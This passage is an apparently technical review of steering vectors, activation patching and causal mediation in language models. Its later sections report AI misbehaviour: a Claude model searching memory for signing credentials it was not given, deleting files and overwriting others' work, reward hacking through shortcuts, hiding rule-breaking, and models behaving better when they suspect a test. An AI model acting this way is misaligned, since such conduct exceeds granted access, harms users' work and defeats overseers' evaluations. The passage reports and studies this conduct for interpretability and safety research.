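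Bigelow and colleagues fitted the equation to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on five sets of questions about personas, with up to 128 examples in the prompt. Its predictions for steering strengths left out of the fit correlated at 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities. It also predicted how many examples the model would need before the persona became the more likely answer, with a correlation of 0.97. Near that point, a slight increase in strength or a few more examples can change the answer.

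The equation fails at large steering strengths, and in one model, phi-4-mini-instruct, steering had no clear effect. The equation also describes the average effect across prompts. If a vector added the same amount to the log odds on every prompt, no prompt would be anti-steerable, so it cannot account for the differences between prompts that Tan and colleagues found.

In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (October 2026), Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues looked for an explanation in what the layers do to activations. They moved an activation around a circle in small steps and passed every point through several more layers. Neighbouring points stayed close together in some regions, which they call basins, but the layers pushed them far apart in the regions between. Activations from real text lay in the basins. On this account, later layers largely correct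 a small push within a basin, but a push across the boundary leads to different output.

One study found that Llama 3 8B Instruct has one basin for complying with a request and another for refusing. Moving only the first response token's activation into the refusal basin made the model refuse a harmless request, and the activations for later tokens mostly stayed in that basin without further steering.

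They also used basins to choose steering strengths. A vector that steers Llama 3.1 8B from English to Chinese should work best when it is just long enough to reach the middle of the Chinese basin, and that length differs from token to token. On 10,000 tokens of web text, 8.2 percent of the model's next tokens were not in Chinese when every token was steered at the best single strength. Choosing the strength for each token by its basin reduced this to 6.6 percent. Trying many strengths on each token and keeping the best gave 3.9 percent, the lowest figure possible with this vector. Choosing by basin therefore closed more than a third of the gap between the single strength and this minimum on web text, but less than a tenth of it on Wikipedia, the source of the text used to tune the single strength. These results give the account some support, though missing the basin does not seem to be the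 main reason that steering fails.

Basins and the belief equation may describe the same thing at different scales. If each prompt has its own boundary, the change could be abrupt on any one prompt and still follow a smooth S-shaped curve when averaged over many prompts.

The effect of steering can also reverse as the steering gets stronger. In one case in the system card, a user asked an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to submit a signed code change without giving it the credentials to sign. The model searched the computer for them and tried to extract them from the memory of a running program. An SAE latent that Anthropic labelled "unsafe and risky code" was active at the time. Steering against this latent stopped the search, and the model worked on the task in ordinary ways. Steering towards it also reduced the searching, because the model declared the task unsafe and refused. In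 some other scenarios, moderate steering towards the latent made the bad action more common, but stronger steering made it rarer.

Anthropic interprets the direction as representing both the action and disapproval of it, and thinks the disapproval has the stronger effect at high strengths. An experimenter who tested only one strength could have concluded either that the latent causes the behaviour or that it prevents it, depending on the strength.

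### Reliability across prompts and behaviours

Early studies mostly reported average effects on a few behaviours. In 2024, Tan and colleagues tested steering vectors in Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat on 40 datasets, most of which had 1,000 questions about a trait or opinion. For many behaviours the vectors had little effect on a typical prompt, and in several datasets almost half of the prompts were anti-steerable, meaning that the vector made the intended behaviour less likely.

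Part of the variation came from how the answers were labelled rather than from the behaviour. The researchers had randomised which option was (A) and which was (B) when they built the vectors, but the models were still easier to steer when the target answer had a particular letter. The favoured letter differed between datasets. A test set in which the target answer is usually (B) could therefore make a vector look much better or worse than it is.

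Vectors that worked on the original prompts usually still worked when the researchers added instructions to the prompt, though less well on average. They transferred better when the unsteered model behaved similarly with and without those instructions. This is a problem in practice, because people mostly want steering to produce behaviour that the model would not otherwise show.

Whether a vector will work is partly predictable from the activations used to build it. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, followed up Braun's finding that well-separated classes make for reliable steering. They used six models from three families and 38 datasets, and computed a signal-to-noise ratio for each dataset and layer:

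‖*v*‖² / (total variance of the positive activations + total variance of the negative activations)

The ratio is high when the two averages are far apart compared with the scatter around each. Its correlation with steerability was 0.76 overall and between 0.69 and 0.82 in the individual models, and was still 0.74 after they controlled for differences between datasets or between layers. They then made artificial activations in which they knew the concept's true direction. The ratio had a correlation of 0.91 with how well the difference in means recovered that direction, which suggests that steering often fails because *v* points the wrong way.

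Some of the relationship might be due to the length of *v* alone. If the strength multiplies a vector of unadjusted length, as in Tan and colleagues' work, a longer vector gives both a higher ratio and a steeper slope. But the average angle between *v* and the individual pair differences, which does not depend on the length of *v*, predicted steerability almost as well. Bhattarai and Alhanai also stress that their evidence is correlational and comes entirely from multiple-choice questions.

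*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found no meaningful relationship between separation and steering quality across 50 behaviours. It measured the distance between the positive and negative activations without comparing it with their scatter, and it scored how strongly the model's responses expressed each trait. Either difference in method could explain the disagreement. Until someone tests the signal-to-noise ratio on free-form text, it is safest to use the ratio only to decide which vectors to try first.

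In practice, a developer would have to choose one steering strength and keep it. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (Ding, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested steering at a fixed strength, using vectors built in four ways. A difference-in-means vector against hallucination raised accuracy on the target questions from 58 to 84 percent in Llama 2 7B Chat, but left it at 58 percent in the 13-billion-parameter version. Vectors built from the main axis of variation in the activations cut the smaller model's accuracy to 28 percent. Adding text to the prompt that gave the smaller model a role to play lowered the difference-in-means vector's score from 0.78 to 0.67.

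### Steering against prompting and fine-tuning

A developer can also change a model's behaviour by prompting or fine-tuning it. In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared these methods with steering on two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They took 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, from the labels of SAE latents and tried to make the models include each one in their answers to unrelated instructions.

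Another language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any of them is zero. A model that only repeats "Golden Gate Bridge" therefore scores zero. For each concept, the researchers chose the steering strength using five instructions and measured the score on five others.

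They also tested how well each method could detect the concept in a text. The table gives averages over two layers in each of the two models. A detection score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Method | Detection | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
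| SAE latent | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute because it trains only small additions to the weights. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, trains a single vector jointly for detection and steering. Prompting steered best, and it did much better on the larger model. Linear probes were among the best detectors but steered worse than most other methods, which fits the distinction between reading and writing directions.

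Later studies have narrowed the gap. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) trained steering to imitate a prompt's effect on the activations. This beat prompting at layer 20 of both models, although the smaller model's answers became noticeably less relevant to the instruction. *Steering LLMs?* (2026), which chose a separate steering strength for each latent, argues that SAEs can outperform simple baselines after all.

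A method can still score highly when steering damages the text. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) recalculated results for 50 concepts with a minimum rating for fluency and relevance. A minimum of 1.0 changed the scores little, but they fell sharply when the minimum was above 1.2, and the methods with the strongest steering effects lost the most.

In experiments on summaries, Braun and colleagues found that steering had a stronger effect than prompting in small models and about the same effect in large ones. Prompting did almost no harm to the text. Using both worked best. In Gemma 3 12B, a steering strength of 0.5 with a suitable prompt changed the sentiment about as much as a strength of 1.5 alone.

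These comparisons measure how well each method controls a model. A direction can help explain a model's behaviour even if a prompt changes that behaviour more effectively, because the prompt's success does not show which internal quantity was responsible.

### Emotion vectors and destructive actions

In its April 2026 system card, Anthropic used steering to help explain why early versions of Claude Mythos Preview sometimes took destructive actions while programming, such as deleting files the user had not asked them to delete or overwriting another developer's work. The researchers collected real cases from internal use, ended each transcript just before the destructive step, and had an early version of the model continue it repeatedly. The model was less likely to do damage if it wrote out some reasoning before acting.

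The researchers then steered the model with a large set of vectors. They built the emotion vectors by comparing activations on stories whose characters felt different emotions, and the persona vectors by comparing activations from models told to act with different personalities. Adding the vectors for "peaceful" and "relaxed" made the model reason less and take more destructive actions. The vectors for frustration and paranoia, and the persona vectors for "perfectionist", "cautious" and "analytical", had the opposite effect.

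The system card plots each effect as the rate under positive steering minus the rate under negative steering, with 95 percent confidence intervals, and does not give the two rates separately. The difference shows the direction of an effect, but it could hide cases like the "unsafe and risky code" latent, where steering in either direction reduced the behaviour.

Anthropic also looked at runs without steering. Activations along the positive emotion vectors were higher in the steps before a destructive action than in similar transcripts where the model stopped to think, while activations along the negative emotion and careful persona vectors were lower. This is only a correlation, but it makes it more likely that these directions also matter in ordinary use.

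The researchers had not expected positive emotion vectors to make the model more destructive. They suggest a parallel with people, who tend to ruminate and feel less able to act when their mood is low. On this reading, positive emotion vectors push the model to act immediately, while negative ones push it to stop and consider the risks.

Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, argues that the vectors may instead track the model's situation, such as whether it has a clear way forward or is running out of options. People describe such situations in emotional language, so a vector built from emotional stories would pick them up too. Steering would still work, but the situation would be the cause rather than the emotion. Peiris points out that the paranoia and perfectionism vectors both made the model more careful, although paranoia is an emotion and perfectionism is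 a character trait. This makes sense if both vectors put the model in a context that calls for caution.

Peiris also cites results on reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score through a shortcut without doing the task properly. In Claude Mythos Preview, activation along a "desperation" vector rose while the model was failing at a task and fell once it found a shortcut. In an earlier study of Claude Sonnet 4.5, steering towards desperation increased reward hacking, but the model's writing stayed composed. Steering away from calm also increased reward hacking, but the writing was visibly agitated. So negative emotions go with worse behaviour here but with better behaviour in the destructive cases. Peiris thinks a single account based on situations explains this more simply than one based on emotions.

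The argument is not decisive. Desperation and paranoia could have different effects, as they do in people, and a state can influence decisions without showing in the writing. Peiris also finds it odd that activation of the hope and satisfaction vectors rose as the model presented an incorrect mathematical proof, but people often feel satisfied with proofs that are wrong. The situational account is also flexible, because once the result is known, one can usually find a description of the situation that fits it.

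Peiris therefore proposes a test on cases that Anthropic has already studied. In two episodes, an early version of the model broke a rule and then hid what it had done. Anthropic reported that SAE latents for concealment and manipulation were active, but did not report the activity of the emotion vectors. If the emotion vectors show little activity while the model is hiding its actions, something other than the emotions they measure drives the concealment, and monitoring a model's emotions would not detect it. If the vectors rise and fall with the concealment latents, Anthropic's reading becomes more plausible.

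## Tracing which components carry the effect

Steering can show that a direction changes a model's answer, but not which attention heads and MLPs compute that direction or act on it. Activation patching, which Chen and colleagues used to study sycophancy, can test these components directly.

### Activation patching step by step

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the usual procedure. For the hydrogen question it could go as follows:

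1. Choose two prompts that differ only in the property of interest. The clean prompt mentions option (B) in a neutral sentence, and the model correctly answers helium. The altered prompt has "I believe the answer is (B)" in its place, and the model answers hydrogen.
2. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations. Researchers call these cached activations.
3. Run the model on the altered prompt, but overwrite the output of one component, such as an attention head in layer 12, with its cached activation. The later layers then compute as usual.
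4. Compare the answer with those from the two unpatched runs.
5. Repeat for every other component of interest.

A normalised score puts the results on a common scale:

score = (patched − altered) / (clean − altered)

Each term measures how strongly the model favours the clean answer in that run. Suppose helium's logit minus hydrogen's is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the altered run and 1 in the patched run. The score is 3/6, so patching this component closes half of the gap between the altered and clean runs. A score of 0 means the patch had no effect on the gap, and 1 means it closed the gap completely. The score is negative if the patch moves the model further from the clean answer, and above 1 if the patch overshoots the clean run.

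Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference to the probability because, as with steering, the same change in the logits can shift the probability a little or a lot. But the logit difference can also mislead. The altered run strongly favours hydrogen, so a patch that merely disrupts the model will lower hydrogen's logit and seem to restore helium. Checking the two logits separately shows whether helium's logit has actually risen.

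The choice of altered prompt determines what patching can find. Swapping activations between "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in" picks out components that deal with the landmark, whereas swapping between the first prompt and its Italian translation picks out components that deal with the language. A component that behaves identically on both prompts scores zero even if the answer depends on it.

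In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) used this to study multiple-choice questions. Some altered prompts changed the correct option's letter, and others changed its content. Their probes and patches suggest that models select an option's content soon after reading the list and attach the letter only when they are about to answer. A patch on the hydrogen question might therefore restore the choice of helium itself or only its letter.

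### Restoring and damaging

The procedure above, called denoising, restores a component in the altered run to test whether that component is sufficient to bring back the clean answer. Researchers can also do the reverse, called noising, by giving a component in the clean run its activation from the altered run. This tests whether the component is necessary for keeping the clean answer.

Restoring a component's clean activation and damaging it can give opposite results. Suppose the output is 1 if components A and B both have their clean activations, and 0 otherwise. If both are altered, restoring only one leaves the output at 0. If both are clean, damaging either one changes the output from 1 to 0. If the output instead needs only one of them to be clean, restoring either one changes it from 0 to 1, while damaging only one leaves it at 1.

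| What the output needs | Gain from restoring A alone | Loss from damaging A alone |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0 | 1 |
| A or B | 1 | 0 |

An investigator who only restored components would miss both parts of the AND circuit, and one who only damaged them would miss both parts of the OR circuit. In the AND circuit, the losses from damaging each part add up to twice the total effect, so they cannot be shares of it.

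Restoring can also make a late component seem responsible for what earlier components computed. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination. Damaging finds both the head and the neuron, but restoring finds only the neuron, because the neuron's clean activation already includes the effect of the head's output. In the hydrogen question, a late head could score highly just because its clean activation already contains the answer. Path patching helps by changing only what one component passes to one specific later component.

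### The gradient shortcut

Exact patching needs a separate run for every component on every prompt. That is manageable for the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, but not for the tens of thousands of neurons in each layer of a large model. Attribution patching estimates each component's effect from a gradient:

estimated effect = ∇*M* · *δ*

Here *M* is the output score, ∇*M* is its gradient with respect to the component's activation in the run that would receive the patch, and *δ* is the new activation minus the old one. *AtP* (2024) explains that two forward passes and one backward pass give an estimate of the effect of patching each component.

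The estimate assumes that the score changes linearly with the activation. Suppose *M* = *a*² and the patch moves *a* from 1 to 3. The true effect is 9 − 1 = 8. The gradient at *a* = 1 is 2 and *δ* is 2, so the estimate is 2 × 2 = 4. The missing 4 comes from the curvature of *M*, and in this case the second-order term, ½ × 2 × 2² = 4, accounts for all of it.

Attribution patching's estimates can be useless in real models. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) reports a correlation of 0.006 between attribution patching and exact patching for the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large. Replacing the gradients with other rules for passing credit back through each layer raised the correlation to 0.956 with the same number of passes through the model.

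*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) traces most of attribution patching's error to curvature in the layers after the patched component, which earlier corrections had ignored. Computing the second-order term for one component takes about three times as much compute as a backward pass. Zhang and Wang suggest screening every component with the first-order estimate, flagging those whose second-order term is relatively large, and correcting only those. In Llama-3.1-8B, dividing each patch into five steps and correcting every step cut the error by up to 82 percent.

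Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, noticed that the estimates for many components on one prompt have errors of the same sign. They patched a small sample of components exactly and shifted the remaining estimates by the sample's median error. In Gemma-2-9B, this left 17 to 26 percent less error than spending the same time checking the largest estimates. All these corrections bring the estimates closer to what exact patching would give, so any problem with exact patching remains.

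### A component's own effect and its interactions

Causal mediation analysis is a branch of statistics that asks how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable, called a mediator. In activation patching the cause is the change of prompt and the mediator is the component's activation. Let *Y*(clean, altered) be the output score when the model receives the clean prompt but the component has its altered activation. The natural indirect effect (NIE) is

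NIE = *Y*(clean, clean) − *Y*(clean, altered)

This is the loss from damaging the component. The gain from restoring it is the pure indirect effect (PIE):

PIE = *Y*(altered, clean) − *Y*(altered, altered)

These definitions follow *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026). In his classic 2001 definition, Judea Pearl used "natural indirect effect" (NIE) for the gain from restoring, so a reported NIE may be either quantity.

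Vaidyanathan and colleagues showed in June 2026 that the two differ by an interaction effect (INT):

NIE = PIE + INT

The PIE is the component's own effect, while the interaction effect measures how much its influence depends on what the rest of the model is doing. In the AND example, A has a PIE of 0 and an interaction effect of +1, which gives an NIE of 1. In the OR example, its PIE is 1 and its interaction effect is −1, which gives an NIE of 0. Such interactions are familiar in medicine. For example, one study linked drinking alcohol to more infection with the stomach bacterium *H. pylori* in younger people but less in older people.

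Transformers are prone to interactions because the residual stream carries information around every component, and later layers combine that information nonlinearly with the component's output. The interaction is small if changing the prompt barely affects the component or barely affects everything else, and it disappears if the later layers respond linearly.

Similar prompts therefore make the two measures agree. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked attention heads by NIE and by PIE and compared the rankings. On a verb agreement task in GPT-2 small, where the prompts differ by one word, the correlation was 0.996. On a task about names, where the altered prompt replaced every name, it was 0.509 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. But very similar prompts can hide part of the mechanism by leaving it unchanged.

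### Finding the indirect object in GPT-2

The task about names is indirect object identification. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". In 2022 Wang and colleagues described a circuit of 26 attention heads that performs this task in GPT-2 small. One set of heads detects that "John" has appeared twice. S-inhibition heads pass on this information, and name mover heads then copy the other name to the output. The circuit also has negative name movers, which push towards the wrong name, and backup name movers, which Wang and colleagues found by ablating the main name movers.

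Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured every head on 1,000 pairs of prompts. The altered prompt in each pair contained three different names, each once. One name mover had the largest effect of its own among the 144 heads, a PIE of +2.575, but an interaction effect of −2.281 reduced its NIE to +0.294, which ranked twelfth. The four backup heads that behave most like name movers fell further, from between 4th and 12th by PIE to between 15th and 128th by NIE.

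Ranking by PIE misses a different part of the circuit, the heads that help to detect the repeated name. All nine of these heads were in the top 26 by NIE, but only one was in the top 26 by PIE. No name repeats in the altered prompts, so restoring one of these heads still leaves the rest of the mechanism without the input it needs.

Groups of heads also interact. Damaging the circuit's 26 heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but damaging all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Damaging only the other 118 heads lowered it by 1.44, so they help the model while the circuit is intact. Once the circuit is damaged, they shift the output towards the wrong name, and damaging them as well raises the logit difference by about 1.1. Researchers usually test a circuit by damaging everything outside it and measuring how much of the behaviour remains, but the contribution of the outside heads depends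 on whether the circuit is working.

### Self-repair

Self-repair happens when later parts of a model compensate for damage to an earlier part. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that ablating one attention layer caused another to compensate. They were surprised that this happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so might encourage it to learn backups.

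In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated individual heads on ordinary text and measured how much later parts of the model compensated. For example, if a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, later parts of the model have made up 0.3. They found that this repair was common in later layers but incomplete on average. It varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

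The final normalisation step, which divides the residual stream by its size, caused part of the repair. Removing a head tends to make the stream smaller, so this step amplifies what remains. Rushing and Nanda estimated that this amplification might account for 30 percent of the repair.

Self-repair can hide the importance of both a main component and its backups. In *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), Gong, Lu and colleagues ablated the three main name movers in GPT-2 small. The logit difference between the names fell by only 0.28 from its original 2.57, because eight backup heads compensated. The name movers therefore look unimportant, and so do the backups when they are ablated while the name movers still work. Ablating both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

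Gong and colleagues looked for such backups by ablating each remaining head twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the main heads, and ranking the heads by how much their effect grew. This identified the known backups with a score of 0.941, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best method that used only the intact model scored 0.665. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the score fell to about 0.40, so the result depends on removing the right heads. Investigators therefore need to know the main heads before they can use the method.

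Some heads that researchers call backups don't fit this description. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that three of the four backup heads most similar to name movers had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were ablated. But the NIE of another backup head rose from 0.05 to 0.31 when they ablated the name movers.

The word "repair" suggests that a component switches on in response to damage. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensation is there all along. They asked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. They varied the signal in these neurons on a scale λ, where 1 is the normal activation, −1 is the activation for the opposite statement and 0 is halfway between. Then they measured the contribution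 *E* of other, later parts of the model:

*E*(λ) = own + γλ

The term "own" is the part's contribution at λ = 0, and the slope γ shows how the part responds to the main neurons. When γ is negative, the part is a counterweight, which opposes the main signal less as that signal weakens. For example, if own = 1 and γ = −3, the part contributes −2 in a normal run and +1 once the signal is gone. This gain of 3 would count as repair in an ablation study, although the part follows the same rule in both cases.

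This account is compatible with backups that seem dormant. With own = 3 and γ = −3, two terms cancel in a normal run, so the part contributes zero and looks inactive. When the signal disappears, its contribution rises to 3.

Of the 81 parts that the main neurons could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Straight lines fitted at three values of λ also predicted the results at intermediate values well. In GPT-2's name circuit, seven of the ten heads tested followed the rule, and all seven were counterweights.

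Ahmad and colleagues also point out that ordinary ablation sets λ to a different value on every prompt, which could explain some of the variation that Rushing and Nanda saw. But their main evidence comes from a single true-or-false task, and a nearly straight response over this range might still follow some other smooth curve. Normalisation explained at most 4.5 percent of the compensation they checked, far less than in Rushing and Nanda's study, so how much each cause contributes may depend on the task and the intervention.

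If ablating one component has little effect, that is weak evidence that the component doesn't matter. Someone studying the hydrogen answer should also try restoring the component, and should ablate suspected groups of heads together. Where possible, they should take replacement activations from a matched prompt, because setting activations to zero can put the model in a state that no ordinary input produces.

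### Patching long answers

Most patching studies look at a single token, such as a name or the letter of an option, but flattery or a change of style spreads over a whole response. *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation* (Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues, 2026) extended patching to such cases. The method, generative causal mediation, starts with two prompts and the model's full response to each. For sycophancy, both prompts ask for a critique of a haiku, but the user loves the haiku in one and hates it in the other.

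The researchers run the model on the first prompt, replace one attention head's activations with those from the second, and compute

log *P*(second response) − log *P*(first response)

where *P* is the probability that the patched model gives to the whole response. The log probability of a response is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, so a difference in tone counts wherever it appears. A high value means that the head moves the model towards the response it would give to a user who hates the haiku. The formula does not subtract the value from an unpatched run, but that value is the same for every head, so it does not affect their ranking. The gradient shortcut works here too.

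They used 50 pairs of prompts for each of three tasks (reducing sycophancy, inducing refusals and writing in verse) and tested three models with 10 to 14 billion parameters. They ranked the heads and steered the top ones. A response counted as a success only if another model gave it full marks for the intended behaviour, relevance and fluency. The success rate, averaged over all settings, was 40 percent for heads chosen by exact patching or by the gradient shortcut, 34 percent for heads chosen by linear probes and 27 percent for random heads. Heads chosen by setting each one's output to zero did no better than random heads, at 26 percent.

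These averages support using patching to choose where to steer, but they are weaker evidence of where sycophancy is located. On the prompts used to build the vectors, steering a random 3 percent of heads could reduce sycophancy with a 100 percent success rate, and in some cases steering every head worked as well as steering a chosen few. The two prompts also differ in whether the user's opinion is positive or negative, so the chosen heads may respond to sentiment in general. On a separate sycophancy dataset, the success rate was only 10 to 30 percent.

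### The route of a steering vector

Patching can also trace the effects of adding a steering vector. In *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026), Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha studied vectors for refusal in three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They compared runs on the same text with and without the vector. At each token where the steered and unsteered models preferred different continuations, they estimated how much every connection between components contributed to the difference. They used a version of the gradient shortcut that averages gradients over ten steering strengths.

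About 10 percent of the connections were enough to recover 85 percent of the vector's effect on the logits, and the connections outside this circuit recovered almost none. Within attention, the vector can act through each head's scores, which set how much the head draws from each earlier position, or through its values, the information it draws. Forcing the steered model to use the unsteered model's scores made steering only about 9 percent less effective on average, whereas doing the same with the values made it 64 percent less effective. The vector therefore mainly changes the information the heads pass on, and hardly changes how much they draw from each position. It also acts through the MLPs, since removing its direct contribution to their inputs made steering 45 percent less effective.

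Cheng and colleagues then compared vectors built in three ways, one by difference in means and two by training. The vectors pointed in rather different directions, with cosine similarities between 0.10 and 0.42 (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). Their circuits still overlapped by about 90 percent or more, and a circuit found for one vector also carried most of the effect of the others. Random circuits of twice the size recovered less than 10 percent of the effect.

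A shared route could explain why Braun's vectors for the same behaviour steered about equally well despite pointing in different directions. But Cheng and colleagues tested only one concept, applied at one layer in each model, and compared the circuits of different vectors in only two of the models. The circuit they found shows how an added vector affects the output, but a model that refuses a request without steering may use other connections.

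## Checking that the named concept causes the change

A steering vector is named after the concept that its contrasting prompts are meant to isolate, but those prompts may also differ in other ways. If suppressing a vector built from prompts about testing makes a model behave worse, that does not by itself show that the model had behaved well because it recognised a test. Tracing the vector's effects through the model does not show this either, because the effects of a mislabelled vector can be traced in the same way.

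Developers check new models for harmful behaviour before release, and the models often write in their reasoning that a scenario looks artificial. If they behave well because they suspect a test, the checks overstate how safe the models are. To investigate this, Anthropic has suppressed what appears to be the representation of test awareness in several of its models and measured how their behaviour changed.

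### Suppressing test awareness in Claude

In safety tests before its release in September 2025, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no misaligned responses, but its reasoning mentioned an evaluation more than 80 percent of the time, according to *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* (Hua et al., 2025). Anthropic's researchers steered against some of the SAE latents that had become much more prominent during alignment training, according to *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*. They also used contrast vectors, such as one for fictional versus real scenarios. Hua notes in *Tim Hua's Shortform* that the model then mentioned testing less often.

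Hua and colleagues report that one vector left misaligned behaviour unchanged and another raised it to 8 percent. The choice of latents also makes any increase hard to interpret. One of the latents that had become more active was for "AI safety", and suppressing it might make a model less attentive to safety whether or not it suspects it is being tested.

In February 2026, Anthropic used four contrast vectors and several comparison vectors for Claude Opus 4.6. The system prompts for the first two contrast vectors came from Hua and colleagues.

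| Vector | One side of the contrast | Other side |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation Awareness | System prompts that indicate an evaluation | System prompts that indicate ordinary use |
| Evaluation Awareness (HA) | The same, followed by a generic user message | The same, followed by a generic user message |
| Testing vs. Conversation | An AI undergoing testing in a simulated conversation | An AI having a conversation |
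| Fiction vs. Real | A fictional scenario | A real scenario |
| Comparison (example) | A train arrives at a station | The train leaves |

The researchers subtracted each vector at every layer, at a strength of 0.1 times the average activation norm. This was roughly the strongest steering that kept garbled or odd output rare.

They then ran automated audits, in which another AI model puts the target model through invented scenarios and a grader scores its conduct. Subtracting the "Testing vs. Conversation" vector made Opus 4.6 mention testing less and misbehave moderately more. Most of the increase came from cooperating with users' attempts at misuse and with harmful system prompts. Its rate of misbehaviour rose above those of unsteered Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 but stayed below that of Sonnet 4.5. The other three vectors and the comparison vectors had much smaller effects.

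Behaviour barely changed in the more targeted tests. In scenarios where the model could sabotage research, blackmail someone or frame them for a crime, misbehaviour stayed near zero with every vector, even where mentions of testing fell sharply. Sycophancy and willingness to help mislead a user also stayed near zero. Accuracy on biology questions did not change significantly, so there was no sign that the model had been hiding its abilities because it suspected a test.

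Anthropic offers two possible explanations for the increase in the audits. One is that Opus 4.6 may help with misuse more often in real use than the tests suggest. The other is that checking whether a request is a test may be part of how the model detects misuse. If so, it would also check real requests this way, and suppressing that check would remove a safeguard that normally operates.

It is also unclear how much test awareness the steering removed. Anthropic used an activation oracle, a model that describes another model's activations in words, on 50 random tokens from each response in the blackmail scenario. A response counted as test-aware if any of the 50 descriptions suggested awareness. Awareness was very common without steering and still fairly common with it, but this rule makes false alarms likely. If the oracle wrongly reported awareness at 2 percent of tokens, about 64 percent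 of responses (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) would count as aware by mistake. The oracle's results also seem inconsistent with those from the natural language autoencoder, in which suspicion was rarer than in the model's written reasoning. If much awareness remained after steering, the near-zero rate of blackmail does not show how the model would behave without that awareness.

Anthropic repeated the experiment on an early version of Claude Mythos Preview with three new vectors, using prompts written by an automated pipeline. The vectors contrasted agents that recognise a test with agents that do not, monitored outputs with unmonitored ones, and agents' behaviour when observed and when unobserved. The steering strength and comparison vectors did not change. This time all three vectors reduced mentions of testing and moderately increased misbehaviour, again mostly cooperation with misuse. The steered model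 still misbehaved less than unsteered Opus 4.6. Its average deception score rose slightly, but no transcript scored above 4 out of 10.

Suppressing test awareness increased deception more in Claude Opus 4.7 than in earlier models. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned testing significantly more often than earlier models, and that its activations could largely distinguish tests from real use. The company judged that test awareness had so far affected behaviour only modestly.

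### When an unrelated vector has the same effect

Anthropic's conclusion depends on the comparison vectors. If subtracting a test-awareness vector increases misbehaviour and subtracting an unrelated vector at the same strength does not, the increase is probably due to what the first vector represents rather than to the disturbance that any steering causes.

The Model Transparency Team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, tried the same method on GLM-5, a model with public weights. The team steered at every layer in the blackmail scenario and used mathematics and tool-use tests to check that the model still worked properly. *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, an AI-generated news summary by Smith, describes the results but gives no rates.

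One comparison vector came from two sentences about placing a book, one on the bottom shelf and one on the top. It changed the rate of blackmail about as much as a vector that contrasted evaluation with deployment. Steering towards "bottom" usually led to blackmail. With steering towards "top", the model often said it was in an evaluation and did not blackmail anyone. Some effects rose and fell as the steering got stronger, and one vector could reduce mentions of testing and also make blackmail less likely in the responses that did not mention a test.

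An average over several comparison vectors can hide effects like these. Suppose five of them change the blackmail rate by −20, −10, 0, +10 and +20 percentage points. Their average effect is zero, but a test-awareness vector that adds 15 points is within their range. The test-awareness vector therefore has to stand out from the individual comparison vectors, not just from their average.

In GLM-5, a large effect on blackmail is not evidence that a vector represents test awareness. The findings on Claude are better supported, because Anthropic also ran comparison vectors and they had smaller effects in the audits. But it tested only a handful, and the GLM-5 results show that testing a few more might have led to a different conclusion.

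The wider hypothesis, that models behave better when they suspect a test, is better supported than the vector's label. The bookshelf vector moved blackmail and mentions of testing in opposite directions, as expected if suspicion restrains the model, wherever the vector came from. But a general shift towards caution could also produce both changes. According to Smith, the team still thinks that Anthropic's experiments probably show models really gaming tests, but wants more work before anyone relies on them. The team's early results suggest that changing what the model thinks a test is for may work at least as well as suppressing the idea that there is a test.

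### Many vectors with one effect

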